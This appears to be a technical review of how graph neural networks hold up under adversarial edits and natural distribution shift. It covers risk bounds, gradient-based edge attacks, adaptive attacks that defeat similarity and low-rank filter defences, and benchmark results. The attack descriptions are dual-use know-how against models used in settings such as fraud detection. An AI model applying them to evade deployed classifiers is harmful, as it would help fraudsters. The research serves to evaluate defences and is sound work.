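# Robustness of graph learning models to adversarial perturbation and to natural distribution shift

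## What adversarial perturbation and natural distribution shift are, and how each is measured

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data in the form of a network, such as people joined by friendships, papers joined by citations or atoms joined by chemical bonds. Banks use GNNs to look for fraud among transactions, and drug researchers use them to predict the properties of candidate molecules. A GNN's accuracy can fall in use for two reasons. Adversarial perturbation is a deliberate edit to the network, adding or deleting a few links or changing the attributes of a few nodes, to make the model err. Natural distribution shift is a change in the data that happens without anyone intending harm. It can happen because time passes, because the model is applied to a different network, or because chemists move on to a new family of molecules.

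Li, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Recent Advances in Reliable Deep Graph Learning*, describe both adversarial perturbation and natural distribution shift as a mismatch between training and test data. In their account, natural shift arises as the data are generated, while an attacker deliberately alters the data afterwards. The shared description as a mismatch does not guarantee that a model hardened against attack will also hold up under natural shift, because that inference rests on conditions that natural shift usually violates.

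### Graphs and graph neural networks

A graph with $n$ nodes is a pair $G = (A, X)$. The adjacency matrix $A$ has a row and a column for every node, with a 1 where two nodes share an edge and a 0 elsewhere. The feature matrix $X$ has one row of numbers per node, which might encode the words a paper contains or the element an atom is.

A GNN works by message passing. In the notation of Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, layer $k$ computes, for each node $v$,

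$$m_v^{(k)} = \text{Aggregate}\big(\{h_u^{(k-1)} : u \in N_v\}\big), \qquad h_v^{(k)} = \text{Update}\big(m_v^{(k)}, h_v^{(k-1)}\big).$$

Here $N_v$ is the set of neighbours of $v$, and $h_v^{(k)}$ is the vector that represents $v$ after $k$ layers, where $h_v^{(0)}$ is its row of $X$. If the aggregation is an average, adding one false link to a node with four neighbours gives the new neighbour a fifth of the weight in the next message. Each further layer spreads the effect one more step through the graph, so the false link also changes the vectors of nodes that it does not connect.

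In node classification, a classifier maps each node's final vector to a label, such as the research field of a paper. In graph classification, the model pools all the nodes' final vectors, often by averaging them, and predicts one label for the whole graph, such as whether a molecule is toxic.

Node classification can be transductive or inductive. In transductive learning, the training graph already contains the test nodes, without their labels, as in Cora and the other standard citation benchmarks. In inductive learning, the test nodes are new. Gosch, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training for Graph Neural Networks*, show that this choice can greatly affect measured robustness. Any transductive model can be modified to store the clean training graph and use it at test time in place of whatever graph it receives. Attacks then cannot change the predictions, and clean accuracy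 stays the same. The model is perfectly robust by the usual measure, but it would be useless on next year's graph because it would still return predictions for the old one. Gosch and colleagues also examined an earlier study's reported gain from adversarial training (training on perturbations recomputed at each step to raise the model's own loss). They found that most of the gain came from provisional labels that leaked information about the clean test nodes.

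### Adversarial risk

Write $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct label, $P$ for the distribution behind the training data and $\ell$ for the loss, in the simplest case 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. The adversarial risk is

$$R_{\text{adv}}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(G,y)\sim P}\Big[\max_{\tilde G \in B(G)} \ell\big(f(\tilde G), y\big)\Big].$$

The perturbation set $B(G)$ contains every graph the adversary may substitute for $G$. For edge perturbations, it usually contains every graph on the same nodes whose adjacency matrix differs from $A$ in at most $\Delta$ pairs of nodes, where $\Delta$ is the budget. For feature perturbations, it contains every graph whose feature matrix $\tilde X$ has each row within some distance $\varepsilon$ of the original row. The maximum is inside the expectation because the adversary sees the graph and the model before choosing a perturbation, and may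 choose a different one for each graph. In node classification on one large graph, the loss is the average over the test nodes, and the adversary must choose a single perturbed graph for all of them.

This formula keeps the label $y$ fixed as the graph changes, which assumes that the edits do not change the correct answer. If they do, a model that keeps its original prediction is over-robust, but the formula counts this as a success.

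A budget that is small relative to the whole graph can be large relative to the number of edges at a single node. The largest connected component of Cora has 2,485 nodes and 5,069 edges, so a 5% budget allows about 253 edge changes. The average node has about four neighbours, so 253 deletions could disconnect some sixty typical nodes. Gosch and colleagues raise the same problem with Cora-ML, a related dataset, where a 5% budget allows 798 changes and the average degree is 5.68. They add a second, local limit on the number of changes around each node.

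Researchers cannot compute the maximum by trying every perturbation, because Cora's component has about 3.1 million pairs of nodes and the adversary may pick any 253 of them. They instead run an attack, a search procedure that finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one. Accuracy under attack is therefore only an upper bound on the true worst-case accuracy. How tight the bound is depends on the attack, and above all on whether it is adaptive, that is, designed with knowledge of the defence. Certificates give a proven lower bound on the worst-case accuracy.

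The formula describes an evasion attack, in which the adversary edits the graph after training. In a poisoning attack, the adversary edits the training graph, which changes $f$ itself. Robustness on the available graphs can also differ from the expectation over $P$. *PAC-Bayesian Adversarially Robust Generalization for Message Passing Graph Neural Networks* (2026) argues that empirical work has not convincingly explained whether robustness on training graphs carries over to unseen ones, even without natural shift.

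### Shifted risk

For natural shift there is no adversary and no maximum. If the model meets data from another distribution $Q$, its shifted risk is

$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(G,y)\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(G), y)\big].$$

$Q$ may produce denser graphs, larger graphs, or graphs in which different kinds of node tend to connect. Node features may also differ, as when papers use a new vocabulary or atoms appear in unfamiliar surroundings. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, finds distribution shift in nearly every field it covers and describes it as changes in graph size, structure, node features and the balance of labels.

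Shifted risk is easier to measure in one respect, since a labelled sample from $Q$ gives an unbiased estimate, but it is hard to find a $Q$ worth measuring. OGB-Arxiv, a benchmark of computer-science papers, splits its papers by publication date. Few datasets include dates, so Bazhenov, Kuznedelev and colleagues split nodes by a structural property instead in *Evaluating Robustness and Uncertainty of Graph Models Under Structural Distributional Shifts* (2023). They rank nodes by their importance in the network, their closeness to a chosen node, or how densely their neighbours interconnect, then train on one end of the ranking and test on the other. The result holds for the $Q$ that the split creates but gives no guarantee for a different $Q$, such as next year's data, whereas a proven adversarial bound covers every graph in the perturbation set.

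A joint distribution over graphs and labels factors into the distribution of inputs, $P(A, X)$, and the relation between inputs and labels, $P(y \mid A, X)$. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation stays the same. For instance, newer papers have fewer citations than older ones, but a paper with the same words and links still belongs to the same field. In concept shift, the relation changes. A burst of small transfers might indicate fraud one year but not the next, after a payment app has made such bursts common.

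Covariate shift and concept shift often overlap in practice. *A Survey of Deep Graph Learning under Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) also counts a change in $P(A, X \mid y)$, the distribution of graph structure and features within each class, as concept shift, and such a change will normally alter the inputs too. Bazhenov and colleagues note that real applications typically show both shifts at once. The distinction still matters because it affects what a remedy can achieve. For example, invariant learning, which trains a model to use only relations that hold in every environment, works only if some such relation still holds after the shift.

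### When adversarial risk bounds shifted risk

Suppose that one can pair graphs from $Q$ with graphs from $P$ so that the two members of every pair have the same label and the graph from $Q$ lies in the perturbation set of its partner. Formally, the pairing is a joint distribution $\pi$ over $(G, y)$ and $(G', y')$ whose first part follows $P$ and whose second part follows $Q$, with $y' = y$ and $G' \in B(G)$ throughout. Then

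$$R_Q(f) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(f(G'), y')\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\ell(f(G'), y)\big] \le \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\max_{\tilde G \in B(G)} \ell\big(f(\tilde G), y\big)\Big] = R_{\text{adv}}(f).$$

Shifted risk cannot exceed adversarial risk. The first equality holds because $G'$ and $y'$ follow $Q$, and the second because the labels agree. The inequality holds because $G'$ is one of the graphs the adversary could choose, so the worst choice is at least as bad as $G'$. The last equality holds because $G$ and $y$ follow $P$.

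This result is familiar outside graph learning, where a stronger version also exists. *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) proves, under mild conditions on the loss, that adversarial risk equals the largest shifted risk over all distributions that a pairing of this kind can reach. *Learning Adversarially Robust Representations via Worst-Case Mutual Information Maximization* (2020) proves the same equality for classifiers when the label stays fixed and the input moves. An adversarial perturbation with a budget is therefore, mathematically, a very restricted kind of distribution shift.

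The bound also applies to some natural changes. For example, if someone downloads a friendship network on Monday and again on Tuesday, the bound applies to the pair of graphs as long as the users and their labels are the same and fewer links have changed than the budget allows. Most of the shifts that people worry about do not meet these conditions.

Concept shift violates the condition that labels stay the same, because the correct label for an identical graph changes. A model that still predicts the old label is then wrong without any edit to the graph, and robustness to edits may only make that wrong prediction harder to change.

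Moving to a different network violates the condition on distance. Two separate social networks share no nodes, so adding and removing edges cannot turn one into the other. If the networks differ in size, one cannot subtract their adjacency matrices. A more general distance could also count node insertions and deletions, but two such networks would be thousands of edits apart, and a budget that large would let the adversary replace the graph.

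The frequencies have to match too. Suppose 99% of the graphs under $P$ are easy and 1% are hard, and that the model fails on the hard ones but no adversarial perturbation makes it fail on the easy ones. Its adversarial risk is 1%. If $Q$ consists only of hard graphs, the shifted risk is 100%, even though every graph from $Q$ also occurs under $P$ with the same label, because the hard graphs under $P$ can match only 1% of $Q$. Li and colleagues call a change in the frequencies of known groups sub-population shift.

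A partial pairing gives a partial bound. With a loss between 0 and 1, the graphs without a partner can add at most their own share of $Q$ to the risk. Campi, Carè and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions*, turn this into a formula. If the best pairing has an average distance of at most $\mu$, then at most a share $\mu/R$ of the pairs can lie further apart than $R$, and so

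$$R_Q(f) \le R_{\text{adv}}(f) + \frac{\mu}{R},$$

where the adversary may now move each input by up to $R$. They derive it for support vector regression and related methods, but this step uses no property of the model. Take $R$ to be the 253 edges of the Cora example and suppose an average distance of 50 edges: the surcharge is about 20 percentage points. A larger $R$ shrinks the surcharge and raises the adversarial risk. Once the average distance reaches $R$, the bound exceeds 1 and is empty. The user also has to know $\mu$, which for a future graph is a great deal to know.

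Even where the bound holds in full, it gives only an upper limit on shifted risk. A defence that lowers adversarial risk from 50% to 40% may leave shifted risk at 20%, or raise it to 30%. Low shifted risk also does not show that a model resists attacks, because $Q$ may never produce the graphs that an adversary would pick. For most real shifts, experiments are therefore needed to determine whether robustness transfers.

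### Random corruption and expected robustness

Much of the experimental literature uses a test that adds noise to the features or changes edges at random, which is neither adversarial perturbation nor natural distribution shift. Random corruption is appealing because it needs no attack algorithm or second dataset.

*Bounding the Expected Robustness of Graph Neural Networks* (Abbahaddou, Ennadir and colleagues, 2024) formally defines expected robustness. A graph is drawn from the data, and a perturbed graph is drawn uniformly from all graphs within distance $\varepsilon$ of it. A model has high expected robustness if its output rarely changes by more than a threshold $\sigma$ between the two. This measure averages over the neighbourhood, whereas adversarial risk takes the maximum. It compares the output on the perturbed graph with the model's output on the original graph, not with the true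 label.

Expected robustness does not imply worst-case robustness, although Abbahaddou and colleagues also state a lemma that it does. They argue that the worst cases are a subset of the neighbourhood, so a random draw is no more likely to land in that subset and move the output than it is to move the output at all. This is true of random draws, but an adversary chooses the perturbation deliberately. If one perturbation in 10,000 flips the prediction, the expected vulnerability is 0.01%, but the adversary succeeds every time. Their bound for feature attacks on the graph convolutional network, a common GNN whose layers average over neighbours and multiply by a learned weight matrix, still holds. It starts from a cap on how far any permitted perturbation can move the output, and where that cap is below $\sigma$, the bound also covers the worst case.

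Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, studied the gap between average and worst case. They sought to explain why classifiers of the time withstood random noise fairly well but failed under tiny chosen perturbations, and linked the answer to the curvature of the boundary between classes. On graphs, the gap also arises because few pairs of nodes share an edge. In Cora's largest component, only about one in 600 pairs does, so flipping 253 pairs at random would delete less than one edge on average. Random flips would therefore hardly ever reproduce an attack that works by deleting particular edges.

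Results from Abbahaddou and colleagues show that testing with random noise can rank defences wrongly. On OGB-Arxiv they compared AirGNN, which adapts how much each node takes from its neighbours, with RGCN, which represents nodes by Gaussian distributions to absorb perturbations. Under the milder of two levels of random feature noise, AirGNN scored 66.5% and RGCN 63.8%. Under a gradient-based feature attack, AirGNN scored 55.7% and RGCN 63.6%. Both models predate 2025, but the reversal has more to do with the test than with the models.

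Random corruption is no better as a stand-in for natural shift, although researchers still use it as one. *Quantifying Distributional Invariance in Causal Subgraph for IRM-Free Graph Generalization* (2025) simulates structural shift by inserting random edges and removing the same number, and finds that accuracy falls as the share of changed edges grows. Changing a molecule this way mostly produces structures no chemist could make, whereas a new family of drug candidates consists entirely of valid molecules. *From Phase Transition to Systemic Failure* (2026) moves the mean of the features by five standard deviations and rescales their covariance, which multiplies the squared error of one large model by 48. It is hard to tell what this implies about any change a deployed model would meet. Real shift has structure. Bazhenov and colleagues point out that older papers in OGB-Arxiv have had more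 time to collect citations, so a split by date shifts importance in the network, age and citation count together, a pattern that no amount of independent noise reproduces.

### A test for transfer

If a model defended against attacks also scores well on a shifted dataset, the defence may have made it more robust, or just better overall.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. Among models with no special robustness training, accuracy on the standard test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on a newly collected one. Higher accuracy on shifted data therefore does not by itself show that a model is more robust. In their example, one model scores 80% on standard data and 75% after the shift, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is more accurate on the shifted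 data, but it loses 14 points where the first loses 5, so Taori and colleagues would call the first more robust.

Their solution is effective robustness, a model's accuracy after the shift minus the accuracy that the trend among ordinary models predicts from its clean accuracy. By this measure they found little or no transfer from robustness to synthetic perturbations, including adversarial ones, to robustness to natural shift. The main exception, which fits the bounding argument rather well, was a test built from neighbouring video frames, which differ little and mostly show the same object. Adversarially trained models beat the trend on this test by 6.7 points on average. Yet among models with the standard ResNet-50 architecture, the adversarially trained ones were on average 8.5 points less accurate on those frames than the same model without the training. Their accuracy fell less because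 it was lower to begin with.

The drop in accuracy alone can be even more misleading on graphs. A classifier that ignores $A$ and uses only each node's features shows no drop under any edge attack, even if its accuracy was poor to begin with.

Measuring effective robustness requires a trend line fitted across many models. Taori and colleagues fitted theirs to 78 standard models. The result also depends on the choice of clean data. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) found that the apparent advantage of some image models shrank once the clean test sets covered what each model had trained on. Studies of graph models rarely compare enough methods to fit a trend line, so a workable substitute is to compare methods with similar clean accuracy and report both the accuracy after the change and the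 drop from clean accuracy.

Suppose a plain GNN scores 80% on clean data, 60% under attack and 70% on a later year's graph. A defence that scores 80%, 70% and 74% on the same three tests shows transfer, because its clean accuracy is the same as the plain GNN's but it loses only 6 points on the later graph instead of 10. A defence that scores 84%, 70% and 74% does not show transfer, because it still loses 10 points on the later graph, and its higher clean accuracy is enough to explain its gain over the plain GNN there.

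## Graph defences re-tested with stronger attacks

For years, most published figures for the accuracy of graph defences under attack were too high. Researchers usually ran an attack against an undefended GNN, then reported the defended model's accuracy on the edited graph. This tested the defence only against edits chosen to fool a different model. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and built a dedicated attack for each of seven. None of the seven was as robust as its original paper had reported.

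### How a gradient-based attack works

An attack on edges is an optimisation problem. In the form that Mujkanovic and colleagues use, the adversary looks for

$$\max_{\tilde A \in \{0,1\}^{n \times n}} \ell_{\text{attack}}\big(f_\theta(\tilde A, X), y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde A - A\|_0 \le 2\Delta.$$

The expression $\|\tilde A - A\|_0$ counts the entries in which the two matrices differ, and the limit is $2\Delta$ because each undirected edge fills two entries. The model's learned weights, $\theta$, stay fixed in an evasion attack but depend on $\tilde A$ in a poisoning attack, so a poisoning adversary has to anticipate the outcome of training.

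The gradient of the loss shows, for every pair of nodes, how fast the loss would rise if their entry in the adjacency matrix changed slightly. But an edge either exists or does not, so its entry cannot change slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) handles this in four steps.

1. Relax the problem. Entries may take any value between 0 and 1. The adversary adds a matrix $P$ of fractional changes to $A$, and the size of each entry of $P$ serves as the probability of flipping that pair.
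2. Raise the loss by moving $P$ a short way along the gradient: $P \leftarrow P + \alpha \nabla_P\, \ell_{\text{attack}}(f_\theta(A+P, X), y)$, where $\alpha$ is the step size.
3. Project back onto the budget. Clip $A+P$ to the range from 0 to 1. If the entries of $P$ still add up in size to more than $2\Delta$, replace $P$ with the nearest matrix that meets the limit. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.
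4. Sample real graphs using the probabilities in $P$, and keep the one with the highest loss among those within the budget.

Mujkanovic and colleagues ran 200 iterations of the attack against a plain graph convolutional network (GCN) and sampled 100 graphs. The final graph can be a weaker attack than the fractional graph it came from, because an edge in a real network is either present or absent.

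An attack's strength also depends on its loss. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, keeps rising as the model becomes more confident in a wrong answer, so an attack on a whole test set can waste edge changes on nodes that the model already misclassifies. A better loss uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class, and flattens out once a node is clearly misclassified.

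Size is another obstacle, since OGB-Arxiv has about 169,000 nodes and therefore some 14 billion node pairs. The PR-BCD attack works on a random block of pairs at a time, keeps the promising ones and redraws the rest. For poisoning, the adversary can compute the gradient through all the training steps, but this takes far more computation than an evasion attack.

### Three filters and the assumptions behind them

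Many defences try to remove the adversary's edges before they do harm, which requires some way to recognise them.

Jaccard-GCN compares the features of linked nodes. In a citation graph, the Jaccard coefficient of two papers is the number of words they share divided by the number of words that occur in either. The defence deletes every edge whose coefficient is at or below a threshold and then trains an ordinary GCN. GNNGuard makes a similar check before every layer, using the current node vectors. It drops edges whose cosine similarity is below 0.1 and weights the others by similarity.

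Both defences rely on homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to resemble each other and share a class. This tendency is strong in citation graphs. In the two that Mujkanovic and colleagues used, 80% and 74% of edges join papers of the same class. Early attacks mostly inserted edges between dissimilar nodes, which made the inserted edges easy to spot.

SVD-GCN filters the whole adjacency matrix at once. A singular value decomposition (SVD) writes the matrix as a sum of simple patterns, ordered by how much each contributes, and the defence keeps only the largest few. This works if real graphs are approximately low-rank, meaning that a few broad patterns, such as large communities, account for most of their links. Its designers had noticed that Nettack, an early attack that picks edges one by one, mainly disturbed the small patterns.

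An adversary who knows Jaccard-GCN's filter can evade it by considering only edges that the filter would keep. Mujkanovic and colleagues needed about half an hour for a first working attack on this defence.

SVD-GCN took them three days, because gradients through the decomposition are unstable. They replaced the filter, for the purposes of the attack only, with an approximation:

$$\text{LowRank}(A + \delta A) \approx \text{LowRank}(A) + \delta A \circ W, \qquad W_{ij} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\Pi_{ii} + \Pi_{jj}).$$

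Here $\delta A$ holds the adversary's changes, $\circ$ multiplies matrices entry by entry, and $\Pi$ is the projection onto the patterns that the filter keeps. The weight $W_{ij}$ estimates how much of a new edge between $i$ and $j$ will survive the filter. It is largest between nodes that dominate the main patterns, typically those with many links, so the attack connects hubs to each other. With a budget of 2% of the edges, the attack reduced accuracy on one citation graph to below 24%, far worse than for a GCN with no defence.

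### The re-evaluation of seven defences

The seven defences date from 2019 to 2021, and Mujkanovic and colleagues chose them before running any experiments. Besides the three filters and RGCN, they tested ProGNN, which learns a cleaned-up graph during training; GRAND, which trains on many copies of the data with random features missing; and Soft-Median-GDC, which replaces the average over neighbours with something closer to a median. They left out adversarial training, partly because an adaptive poisoning attack on it would take an extreme amount of computation.

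They tested on Citeseer and on a graph they call Cora ML, which is the same size as the Cora component described earlier. They tuned each defence and the undefended GCN to do as well as possible against the new attacks without losing clean accuracy, so poor settings are unlikely to explain the results.

For each budget they kept the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved, including attacks designed for other defences. This gives a curve $c(b)$ of accuracy against budget $b$. To reduce the curve to one number, they compared it with the accuracy $a_{\text{MLP}}$ of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network that sees only node features and ignores edges:

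$$\text{RAUC} = \int_0^{b_0} \big(c(b) - a_{\text{MLP}}\big)\, db.$$

The upper limit $b_0$ is the budget at which the curve falls to the MLP's accuracy. Beyond it, the user would do better with the MLP, which ignores the graph. The relative area under the curve (RAUC) is rescaled so that the MLP scores 0% and a model that is always right scores 100%.

Suppose the MLP is 60% accurate. One defence's accuracy falls in a straight line from 84% to 60% as the attack budget rises to 10% of the edges. Another's falls in a straight line from 70% to 60% as the budget rises to 20%. Before rescaling, the areas between their accuracy curves and the MLP's are 120 and 100. The second defence loses accuracy much more slowly but scores lower because it starts only 10 points above the MLP. The score addresses the problem that a model which ignores edges is perfectly robust to edge attacks, but it mixes clean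 accuracy with resistance to attack, so it cannot replace a comparison at matched clean accuracy.

The adaptive attacks lowered the area scores by 40% on average, and the drop was statistically significant in 85% of cases. Almost half of the defences did worse than the plain GCN, and most of the others made little difference. GRAND and the soft-median defence kept an advantage in some settings, though a smaller one than their designers had reported. GRAND's advantage was clearer on Citeseer than on Cora ML, which is a reason not to generalise from two small citation graphs. The pattern was the same in a single run on OGB-Arxiv, where a filter similar to Jaccard-GCN gave some protection against an attack designed for the GCN but was slightly less accurate than the GCN under an adaptive attack.

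These comparisons probably still overstate how robust the defences are relative to the GCN. Researchers had spent years improving attacks on the GCN, whereas each defence faced a dedicated attack for the first time, so the GCN's measured accuracy is likely closer to its true worst case.

Models with higher clean accuracy also had higher RAUC. Part of this is built into the score, since the curve starts at clean accuracy.

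Mujkanovic and colleagues published the edited graphs as a quick test for new defences. If one of the graphs removes a defence's advantage, the defence is not robust in the worst case. Passing the test is much weaker evidence that a defence is robust, because in 15 of 16 comparisons the most damaging graph for a model was one made specifically for it. They point out that SVD-GCN would have partly passed if the collection had not included the graphs made to defeat it.

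### The 2026 benchmark

Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger comparison in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*. They used 453,461 training runs, about 355,000 to choose hyperparameters and about 99,000 to evaluate attacks. They tested six published attacks and a simple baseline on six datasets. The abstract reports eight defences, but the results include nine.

Their attacks aim at one node at a time and may change between one and five edges. The adversary knows the training data and labels but not the model, and so trains a stand-in, usually a GCN, and attacks that. Every target is a node that the model classified correctly beforehand, and the score is the percentage of targets that it then gets wrong. On Cora, evasion attacks that changed a single edge gave these results:

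| Attack | Plain GCN, % misclassified | GNNGuard, % misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| Simple random baseline | 13.20 | 6.27 |
| FGA | 27.87 | 6.67 |
| Nettack | 29.60 | 6.80 |
| PGD | 29.33 | 6.80 |
| PR-BCD | 32.13 | 8.13 |
| SGA | 26.27 | 8.40 |
| GOttack | 28.53 | 8.40 |

PR-BCD was the strongest attack on the GCN, and GNNGuard cut its success by three-quarters. PR-BCD benefited from the surrogate model also being a GCN. Against three other undefended architectures, it was often less effective than simpler attacks.

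The baseline uses no gradients. It chooses with equal probability whether to add or remove an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes and links the target to the one with the most neighbours. To remove one, it draws a sample of the target's neighbours and cuts the link to the one with the largest feature values, counting both its own features and those of the nodes around it. The procedure takes a fraction of a second for 50 targets on Cora.

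This baseline was often the best attack available on defended models. With a single edge, it made GRAND misclassify 34.13% of targets on Cora, compared with an average of 16.26% across all seven attacks. The optimised attacks had been optimised against a different model, and they must have been far from the worst case for GRAND, since the worst case is at least as bad as anything random choice can find.

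Most of the other defences offered only modest protection, even in this favourable setting. Averaged over the seven attacks on Cora, changing one edge flipped 26.7% of targets for the plain GCN, 26.8% for RGCN, 22.3% for GCORN and 18.6% for RUNG, compared with a much lower 7.4% for GNNGuard. GCORN is the defence that Abbahaddou and colleagues derived from their bound on expected robustness, and RUNG is a 2024 method that gives less weight to edges between very different nodes.

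### Target selection and node degree

Earlier studies often followed the Nettack paper and attacked 40 nodes: the ten with the largest margins, the ten with the smallest, and 20 at random. Few of these have many neighbours, because few nodes in a citation graph do. Ngo and colleagues used 50 targets, including the ten with the highest degree (number of neighbours) and the ten with the lowest. Selecting targets partly by degree lowered the measured success of attacks on undefended models by 9.8 percentage points on average, and by as much as 26 points on Pubmed, a larger citation graph.

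Nodes with more neighbours were harder to attack. In evasion tests of undefended models on Cora, three of the strongest attacks together changed the predicted class of about 88% of targets with one neighbour, 61% of those with five, and 31% of those with ten. Ngo and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations overstated both the power of attacks and the fragility of GNNs.

Part of this result comes from giving every node the same attack budget. One edge is 100% of the neighbourhood of a node with a single neighbour, but 5% of the neighbourhood of a node with twenty. When Mujkanovic and colleagues set the budget for single-node attacks as a percentage of the target's degree, the effect disappeared, and five changes flipped nodes with five neighbours as often as one change flipped nodes with one neighbour. Well-connected nodes are therefore harder to attack with a fixed number of changes,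 but not when the number of changes grows in proportion to their degree. A fraudster who has to open a new account for every false link is closer to the fixed-budget case. For nodes with one neighbour, replacing that neighbour may also change the correct label.

A high degree does not protect nodes on every graph. Squirrel, a network of Wikipedia pages, has about 42 edges per node, compared with about two on Cora, but changing a single edge still made a plain GCN misclassify 69.87% of target nodes.

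The average over 50 hand-picked targets also does not estimate accuracy on the whole test set, because ten of the targets are the best-connected nodes that the model classifies correctly, and such nodes are rare in the graph. A different mix of targets would give a different average even with the same model and attack.

### Graphs whose neighbours differ

Squirrel and Chameleon, another network of Wikipedia pages, are heterophilous, meaning that linked nodes tend to belong to different classes. On undefended models, changing one edge flipped an average of 34% of targets in these two graphs, compared with 28% in the three citation graphs. Changing five edges flipped fewer targets in the heterophilous graphs (47%) than in the citation graphs (52%).

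The ranking of attacks also changed on Squirrel. Nettack, the strongest attack overall on the citation graphs, flipped only 1.87% of a plain GCN's targets there with one edge, while PR-BCD flipped nearly 70%. Testing with Nettack alone would have made the GCN look almost invulnerable.

GNNGuard's assumption fails on these graphs, which affected its results in different ways. On Squirrel, an average of 31% of its targets flipped after one edge change, over four times the rate on Cora. On Chameleon, no targets flipped under any attack or budget, because GNNGuard had deleted every edge in the graph and was classifying each page in isolation.

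That zero would look very different under RAUC, which does not reward a model for ignoring the graph. The misclassification rate in the 2026 benchmark covers only nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack, so it does not penalise poor clean accuracy. The paper interprets the low rates in two incompatible ways. Its main text takes the lower misclassification on heterophilous graphs as evidence that defences work better there. An appendix, however, describes GRAND's fall from 19% to 3% as a sharp deterioration, although a lower rate means that fewer attacks succeeded. Without clean accuracy, the rate cannot show whether a defence uses the edges safely or has stopped using them.

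### Attacks that take the defence into account

Ngo and colleagues leave fully adaptive attacks out of their main comparison because they want to model a practical situation in which neither side knows the other's method. GNNGuard's 8.13% therefore measures protection against an adversary who prepared for a GCN, and the worst case could be much higher. Mujkanovic and colleagues had to rearrange GNNGuard's filter during their attack so that it would not hide the gradient of edges below the threshold. Their strongest attacks on it linked nodes with very similar features and relied on deletions more than attacks on most other models did. An adversary preparing for a GCN has no reason to look for that combination.

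The benchmark reports an adaptive version of PR-BCD for only two defences, RGCN and ElasticGNN, and not for GNNGuard. Ngo and colleagues describe the differences from the ordinary version, which is prepared on a GCN, as marginal. In some cases the adaptive version was weaker. On Cora, with one edge changed, it flipped 27.73% of RGCN's targets, while the ordinary version flipped 32.40%. Knowing the defence cannot make the best available attack weaker, because an adversary can run both versions and keep the better result, so the adaptive search was probably poor. Mujkanovic and colleagues found that such searches often need careful adjustment for each defence, including other losses, better starting points and replacements for unstable components.

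The two studies are therefore compatible, because GNNGuard may well stop most attacks prepared on another model and still fail against one prepared for it. The 2026 benchmark adds broad evidence about adversaries who do not know the defence, covering newer defences and more kinds of graph. It does not overturn Mujkanovic and colleagues' findings about attacks designed for a specific defence.

### Training and test data from one graph

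Neither study tests natural shift. Mujkanovic and colleagues randomly split the nodes of each graph into 10% for training, 10% for validation and 80% for testing, and Ngo and colleagues used the same proportions on their five smaller datasets. Training and test nodes therefore come from the same network and period. In the earlier notation, both studies estimate adversarial risk under $P$, with no second distribution $Q$.

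Ngo and colleagues used OGB-Arxiv's standard split, which puts newer papers in the test set, but their scoring removes the effect of time. They attacked only papers that the model had classified correctly, so the score excludes papers it got wrong because the field had changed. They also tested only undefended models on this dataset, so there are no defences to compare.

The transductive set-up makes the problem worse, because the model sees the clean test nodes during training. In a 2020 competition, attackers injected new nodes into an academic network. *Graph Robustness Benchmark* (Zheng, Zou and colleagues, 2021) explains that defenders could therefore memorise the legitimate nodes and treat any others as hostile. Such a defence would also reject genuine papers added later.

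Their benchmark therefore hides the test nodes during training and attacks only afterwards. In one scenario the adversary edits existing edges or features, and in another it adds nodes, which is often easier in practice. Hiding the test nodes prevents memorisation and is closer to ordinary use, where a model trained on existing users has to classify new ones. However, the hidden nodes belong to the same network as the training nodes, so a good score is little evidence of robustness on another network or in a later year. The adversary also does not know the defence, so the benchmark is open to Mujkanovic and colleagues' objection to non-adaptive tests.

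These experiments do suggest how the defences might behave under natural shift. A similarity filter removes links between dissimilar nodes, whether the links are false or genuine. If researchers begin to cite more work from other fields, or if a company moves its model to a network where people mostly deal with strangers, GNNGuard and Jaccard-GCN should discard more genuine links. SVD-GCN could also discard the links of a small new community if they do not yet form one of the graph's main patterns. GNNGuard deleted every edge in Chameleon, even though Ngo and colleagues had trained it from scratch and chosen its hyperparameters on that graph. This is only indirect evidence about shift, because the model was not moved from another graph.

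## Graph models tested on new periods, new networks and changed structure

Researchers can test a model under natural shift by training on an early period and testing on a later one, training on one network and testing on another, or dividing a single network by some property of its nodes. A model can look stable under one split of a dataset and fragile under another split of the same data.

### Real shifts and constructed splits

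Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Handling Distribution Shifts on Graphs*, widened the usual time gap between OGB-Arxiv's training and test papers. They trained on papers from before 2011, validated on papers from 2011 to 2014, and tested on three later periods, leaving the test papers out of the training graph. With ordinary training, GraphSAGE, a common GNN, correctly classified 42.1% of papers from 2014–2016 and 36.7% of papers from 2018–2020.

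Models have also been tested on networks they were not trained on. On Twitch, a streaming site, the task is to predict whether a user streams mature content. Models were trained on the German network, validated on a British one and tested on five others, including the French and Russian ones. Facebook-100 contains the social networks of separate American campuses, so a model can be trained on three campuses and tested on three others.

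| Test | What differs between training and test data | Origin of the shift |
|---|---|---|
| OGB-Arxiv by year | Publication date | Real change over time, within one growing network |
| Elliptic | Date of Bitcoin transactions | Real change over time, across separate snapshots |
| Twitch, Facebook-100 | Region or campus | Real difference between separate networks |
| OGB-Arxiv or Cora by degree | Number of citation links | Constructed from one network |
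| Popularity, locality, density | Position of a node in the network | Constructed from one network |

A constructed split uses real nodes and edges, but the researcher chooses which ones the model sees during training. The split is realistic to the extent that someone collecting data would leave out the same nodes.

### The GOOD benchmark

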